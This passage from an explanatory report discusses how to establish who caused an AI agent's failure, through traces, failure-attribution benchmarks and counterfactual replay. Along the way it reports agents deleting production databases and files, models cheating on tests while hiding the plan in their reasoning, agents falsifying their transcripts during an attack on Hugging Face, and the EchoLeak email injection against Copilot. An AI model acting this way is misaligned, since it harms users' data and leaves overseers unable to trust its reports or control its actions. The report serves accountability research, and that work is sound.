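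The two sides also count different things. The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to help. Both numbers may be right. The referrals are evidence that a safeguard worked some of the time, while the flags suggest that OpenAI had the information to do more, such as ending the conversations. Neither number establishes whether he would have lived if OpenAI had done more, which is the but-for question, and neither does an earlier risk of suicide.

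On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, an important concession on general causation. Specific causation depends on the conversations themselves. Both sides have them, which is rare in such disputes, but the public has seen only extracts. OpenAI complained that the family's extracts lacked context and filed fuller transcripts under seal. When it filed its answer, the case was heading for a jury trial and no court had ruled on the misuse defence.

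### The agent's confession

After PocketOS lost its database, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied with a list of the rules it had broken, and he presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing". News reports quoted the reply widely, as they had quoted the Replit agent's talk of panic a year earlier. Such confessions are doubtful evidence, but later headlines quoted them too. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*, quoted a Claude Code agent that had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. In November 2026 the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quoted another agent blaming its own "carelessness". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers to take the details with a grain of salt because some of them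 came from the chatbot.

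## How can an agent's error be told apart from its user's?

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted PocketOS's data, the model had no memory of the decision beyond the text of the conversation. It generated its answer from that text, which included its instructions and the commands it had issued. Such an answer can be accurate about which rules a command broke, because both are in the conversation, but it is much less reliable about why the model issued the command.

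### What a model's account of itself is worth

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The answer was right, but the explanation didn't match the calculation the researchers had traced.

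Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is better evidence than a confession because the model produced it before anyone complained, and its later steps can draw on it. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) warn in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that written reasoning does not always match the process that produces the action. Another Anthropic experiment from 2025 measured this mismatch by adding hints to test questions. When the models used a hint to choose an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39 percent of the time. Both models are old and current ones may behave differently, so an investigator would have to repeat the test on the model in dispute.

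Training can make an agent's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI study in which a model's reasoning openly set out a plan to cheat on a coding test. Penalising such reasoning during training can teach a model to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. A plan to delete a database in an agent's reasoning is therefore strong evidence that the model chose the deletion, while innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that it did not.

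How often a model openly corrects a mistake also depends on whose mistake it appears to be. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, with the wording unchanged, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The model then openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A model may therefore overlook an error in its own text that it would point out in a user's.

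An investigator could test how strongly a confession indicates an agent's error by asking copies of the agent about failures they did not cause and counting how often they confess. Suppose the copies confess 90 percent of the time when they deleted the data, and 80 percent of the time when the trace shows that a server fault deleted it. With these invented rates, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so a confession hardly changes the odds that the agent deleted the data.

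### What the trace has to hold

A trace is better evidence than an agent's confession, but it has to contain the facts in dispute. To decide what to record, Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of a failure into three groups. System factors, such as the agent's training, standing instructions and harness, are part of the product wherever it runs. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as a vague request, a credential that allows too much, or a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handled the task, and they arise from the other two groups.

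When an agent deletes current records after a request to "clear out the old customer records", the cognitive error could be any of four kinds. The agent may have overlooked the date field (observation), taken "old" to mean customers who signed up long ago (understanding), chosen to delete when it could have asked (decision-making), or written a faulty filter into the command (execution). Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe behaviour, without assuming that the model thinks as people do.

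The three groups do not neatly separate the maker's faults from the user's. The credential at PocketOS was a contextual factor, for example, but the hosting company had designed it and the customer had created and stored it. Determining responsibility requires a trace with at least the following records.

| Record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and user messages, exactly as the model received them | Whether anybody asked for the action or forbade it |
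| Model version, settings and any random seed | Whether an investigator can run the same system again |
| Every tool call, with its full contents and result | What the agent did, and what information it had |
| Permissions, and where each credential came from | Who made the action possible |
| Approvals, with the text on the screen and the time | What the user agreed to |
| The state of files, databases and other tools before and after | What the damage was, and whether the agent had misread the situation |

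Most of these come from the framework, which does not list approvals separately. Approvals may matter most in a dispute between user and maker. A log entry that reads "user approved" supports the maker if the screen warned that the command would delete 40,000 records, but not if it showed only a line of code.

The model's inputs matter because they can differ from what the user typed. The harness may shorten a long conversation or add text from a file. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked a model to find the step that caused each failure. The model chose the right step in 30 percent of runs when it had complete traces, and in 17 percent when it lacked the inputs and the description of the system. The researchers also reviewed 184 older logs that recorded only outputs, and judged that a developer could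 not reliably identify the cause in at least 21 percent of them.

A trace might sometimes rule out the user as the cause without showing how the software failed. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues note that the public accounts don't establish whether the model mistook the attacker's text for a trusted request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The model's inputs and written reasoning could help an investigator determine which happened, though the reasoning has the weaknesses described above.

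These records may not last long. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025 and had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for an initial period and extending that period after an incident. If an agent can do serious harm, such as by spending a user's money, they recommend the longer period from the start.

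A complete trace can also be false, because the harness that made an error may also write the record of it. This is another case of the common-mode problem. Agents can also interfere with their own records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some of them had worked out how to run one command while the transcript showed another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such substitutions, all small experiments that were easy to spot.

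The best check is a record that neither the agent nor its harness can alter. For example, if an agent deletes a database at a hosting company, the company's own log should show which command arrived, when, and with which credential.

### Why reading the code settles less

Michael Barr could trace Toyota's code from a dead task to an open throttle, and an auditor can examine a harness in the same way. The auditor can check, for example, whether the approval check runs before every deletion and what the harness does if the user closes the window without answering. Faults in the harness can easily look like the model's mistakes. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages.

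An auditor can't check a model line by line. The program that runs it is fairly short, but the model's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. No single weight holds the rule "ask before deleting", so the auditor can't look it up and check it. Researchers can trace some internal calculations, as they did with the addition, but a sum is far simpler to explain than a decision in the middle of a long task.

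The developer's records may not identify the cause either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, might have caused the problem in combination.

An auditor has to study the model more as they would a driver than as they would throttle software, by measuring how often it makes a given mistake under given conditions. Such an audit gives weaker proof of what the model can never do than an audit of throttle software would. But an investigator can put the same model back in the same situation hundreds of times, which is an advantage over studying drivers.

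### Programs that look for the decisive step

A single run can have more than a hundred steps, so developers often use another model to find the step that went wrong in the trace, a task researchers call failure attribution. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that tests this task on failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Humans labeled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best method at the time identified the right agent in about 54 percent of cases and the right step in about 14 percent.

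Another project from 2025, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), classifies the mistakes. Its creators studied 150 traces with expert annotators and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). They grouped these into system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result. They then had a language model label a larger set, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Such labels help spot common weaknesses, but a mistake in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that MAST's creators also found failures in checking the result in many successful runs.

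Attribution improved considerably in 2026. *FALAT* (2026) searches along the dependencies between steps to follow a bad result back to its source. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) narrows the trace to a few candidate steps before another method chooses between them. The table gives their best results alongside those of Chen and colleagues. The test sets differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

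| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on Who&When in 2025 | 54% | 14% |
| *FALAT*, algorithm-generated runs | 68% | 46% |
| *FALAT*, hand-crafted runs | 73% | 29% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution* | 72% | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace and replay | 67% | 33% |

A newer model does not solve the problem without a better method. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna read traces step by step and found the right step in 16 to 32 percent of cases, depending on the test set. On the hand-crafted runs, though, *FALAT* came within five steps of the right one 53 percent of the time. That would save a developer a lot of reading, but it would not be enough proof for a court.

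Some high scores on other benchmarks are weaker evidence of skill than they appear, because a simple rule can also score high. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a rule that always blames the last step, whatever the trace contains. The rule was right 88 percent of the time on one set of customer-service tasks and 96 percent on another. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a similar shortcut in a benchmark whose makers had inserted the errors themselves. Choosing the last step with any written reasoning gave the right answer 99.7 percent of the time.

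The human labels are uncertain as well. Chen and colleagues' annotators, working independently, agreed only moderately well on which step was at fault (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their rule for hard cases blames a fact-checking agent if it lets through a fact that another agent invented. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the failure would not have happened without both mistakes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible attributions, and that benchmarks with a single right answer have made models look worse than they are.

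The main limitation of these benchmarks for disputes with users is that they test for which part of the *system* failed, so "the user's request was unclear" is usually not a possible answer. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. That was reasonable for a study of agents' mistakes, but a test on the other 88 can't show whether a program would recognise a failure that was not the agent's fault, which it would have to do to settle a dispute between a user and a maker.

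### Running the failure again

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause directly, by running the but-for test as an experiment. The investigator restores the situation as it was before the failure, changes one factor, lets the agent continue, and sees whether it still fails.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to grade the models that diagnose agents' failures. The agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds. When an agent fails a task, a diagnosing model reads the trace and replaces one action. The simulation returns to the moment before that action, and the original agent continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own action. Both sets of runs are needed because the agent may succeed by luck on a second try. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

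Grok 4.7 did best of 13 models on 62 failures, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Making a strong model replace the last action lowered its score by 17.1 points, so this shortcut, which had worked on labelled traces, did not work here. Canale and Soulis caution that a repair can work without being made at the original cause.

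To compare the user's part in a failure with the software's, an investigator has to change more than the agent's actions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes five possible changes: sample the agent's decision again, force a different action, alter what a tool returned, edit the conversation, or switch to another model. Editing the conversation can test whether the user's wording contributed to the failure, and switching models can test whether the maker's choice of model did. Sampling the decision again with everything else unchanged measures how much of the outcome was due to chance.

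A model can respond differently to identical input, so a single replay cannot show whether the factor that the investigator left in place caused the failure. The investigator has to run each version of the replay many times and compare the failure rates.

Restoring the situation exactly is also hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a model, in a simulation whose tools failed at random. They saved 24 situations, restored a copy of each, and compared how the copies continued with the original runs. Nine of the 24 copies diverged from the original when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and 20 diverged when the failure rate was 20 percent. The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, all 24 copies matched.

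Comparing copies restored from the same file would not have revealed the problem, because those copies agreed with each other every time. Investigators need to compare an unchanged replay with the original run. In this experiment, the two differed along the way but ended with the same score. Nobody has measured whether such differences would change what a real model does, and exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a company's servers.

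An early mistake can also change things outside the conversation. Suppose an agent misreads a date, moves some files as a result, and deletes the wrong folder an hour later. If the investigator corrects the date in the conversation but leaves the files where they are, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the full effect of the misreading, the investigator has to start the replay before it.

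The systems around the agent also change. Soon after PocketOS lost its database, Railway added a 48-hour delay to the command that had deleted it, so rerunning the agent against Railway's current service would make the deletion look harmless. To reproduce the original conditions without deleting real data, an investigator needs a copy of the service as it was that day. But an agent that recognises the copy as a test may behave differently.

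Investigators may also be unable to run the model involved. METR found that about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just attacked another company, but it prevented METR from replaying the incident. A replay with a newer model would show only how the newer model behaves.

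### The probability of necessity

Replays can also give a number for how much one factor mattered. The probability of necessity is the chance that a failure that did happen would not have happened without the factor:

probability of necessity = (P(failure with factor) − P(failure without)) ÷ P(failure with factor)

This is the formula used earlier for the share of wrong-pedal crashes due to a car's design, in a different arrangement.

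In an invented case, an agent with a powerful credential deletes current customer records after the user types "clear out the old customer records". An investigator replays the task 200 times from the beginning, and the agent deletes current records in 60 of them. In another 200 replays, the investigator changes the instruction to specify customers who have bought nothing since 2020, and the agent deletes current records in 6. In a final 200, the investigator restores the original instruction but uses a credential that allows changes only to an archive of old customers, and the agent never deletes current records.

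| Factor | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | 30% | 3% | (0.30 − 0.03) ÷ 0.30 = 0.90 |
| Broad credential | 30% | 0% | (0.30 − 0) ÷ 0.30 = 1.00 |

There is about a 90 percent chance that a clearer instruction would have prevented this deletion, and a narrower credential would almost certainly have prevented it. The two values add up to 1.90 because most of the deletions needed both the vague instruction and the broad credential, so removing either was enough to prevent them. The values therefore can't be shares of blame, which would add up to 1.

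The formula assumes that nothing else differs between the two sets of runs. Replays can meet this condition because the investigator chooses what to change. Ordinary usage records often don't, since customers who write vague instructions may also tend to hand out broad credentials.

It also assumes that the factor never *prevents* a failure. Suppose the clearer instruction would have stopped all 60 of the original deletions but caused 6 new ones, perhaps because the agent mishandled the date. The true probability of necessity would be 1.00, but the formula would give 0.90. If this assumption fails, the formula gives only a minimum for the true probability.

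The number of replays also limits the precision. With 60 and 6 failures, the 95 percent range for the vague instruction is roughly 0.77 to 0.96. No failures in 200 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent by the 3/n bound, so the replays alone put the value for the credential at 0.95 or higher. The database would refuse the command whatever the agent did, which is a better argument here than the count.

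Comparing the user's request with an unrealistic alternative can bias the result even when the arithmetic is right. A maker could, for example, choose a page of precise instructions that no customer would write. A fairer comparison would use the wording of ordinary careful users. If most of them also type something like "clear out the old customer records", the maker should have expected it, and the vague instruction begins to look like a design-induced error.

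The investigator should test the maker's choices in the same way. If another model, given the original instruction and credential, deleted current records in 15 of 200 runs, the probability of necessity for the choice of model would be 0.75. An agent that asked "What counts as old?" before deleting anything might delete current records even less often. In that case, the user, the maker and whoever issued the credential could each have prevented the deletion. Deciding who *should* have done so requires judging what each of them knew and how easily they could have acted.

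### Who could investigate

An independent investigator would need the complete trace, a matching record from someone other than the maker, the harness code, and a working copy of the same model and its environment. Access to training records would help explain why the model behaves as it does. The investigator would also need enough time and the right to publish the findings.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had some of these. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read unredacted reasoning and had about 1,300 transcripts, which covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board where the agents had planned the attack. OpenAI supplied more data on request. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

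OpenAI also set the dates and the seven questions that the investigation covered, and these excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that, except where noted, the removals were not important to its conclusions. METR was not fully independent, because it would need OpenAI's permission to investigate the company again. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

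The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious. A model from another developer would have been a useful check.

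The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. Security firms could do part of this work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names CrowdStrike among the advisers that checked its main findings. Such firms know how to reconstruct a break-in from server logs, but the client chooses and pays them. The UK AI Security Institute has the technical skill and does not depend on the companies for money, but testing a model with its developer's cooperation is different from forcing a developer to hand over evidence.

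For an ordinary dispute over a deleted database, a court-appointed expert may be enough. The invented case needed 600 replays, or 800 with the second model. At an assumed two dollars each, 800 replays would cost $1,600, far less than most lawsuits, if the maker still had the model and the trace. Serious accidents would be better suited to a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which looks for causes without deciding who must pay. An AI version would need the legal power to demand traces and make companies keep the model in working order, and staff who could run the replays themselves.
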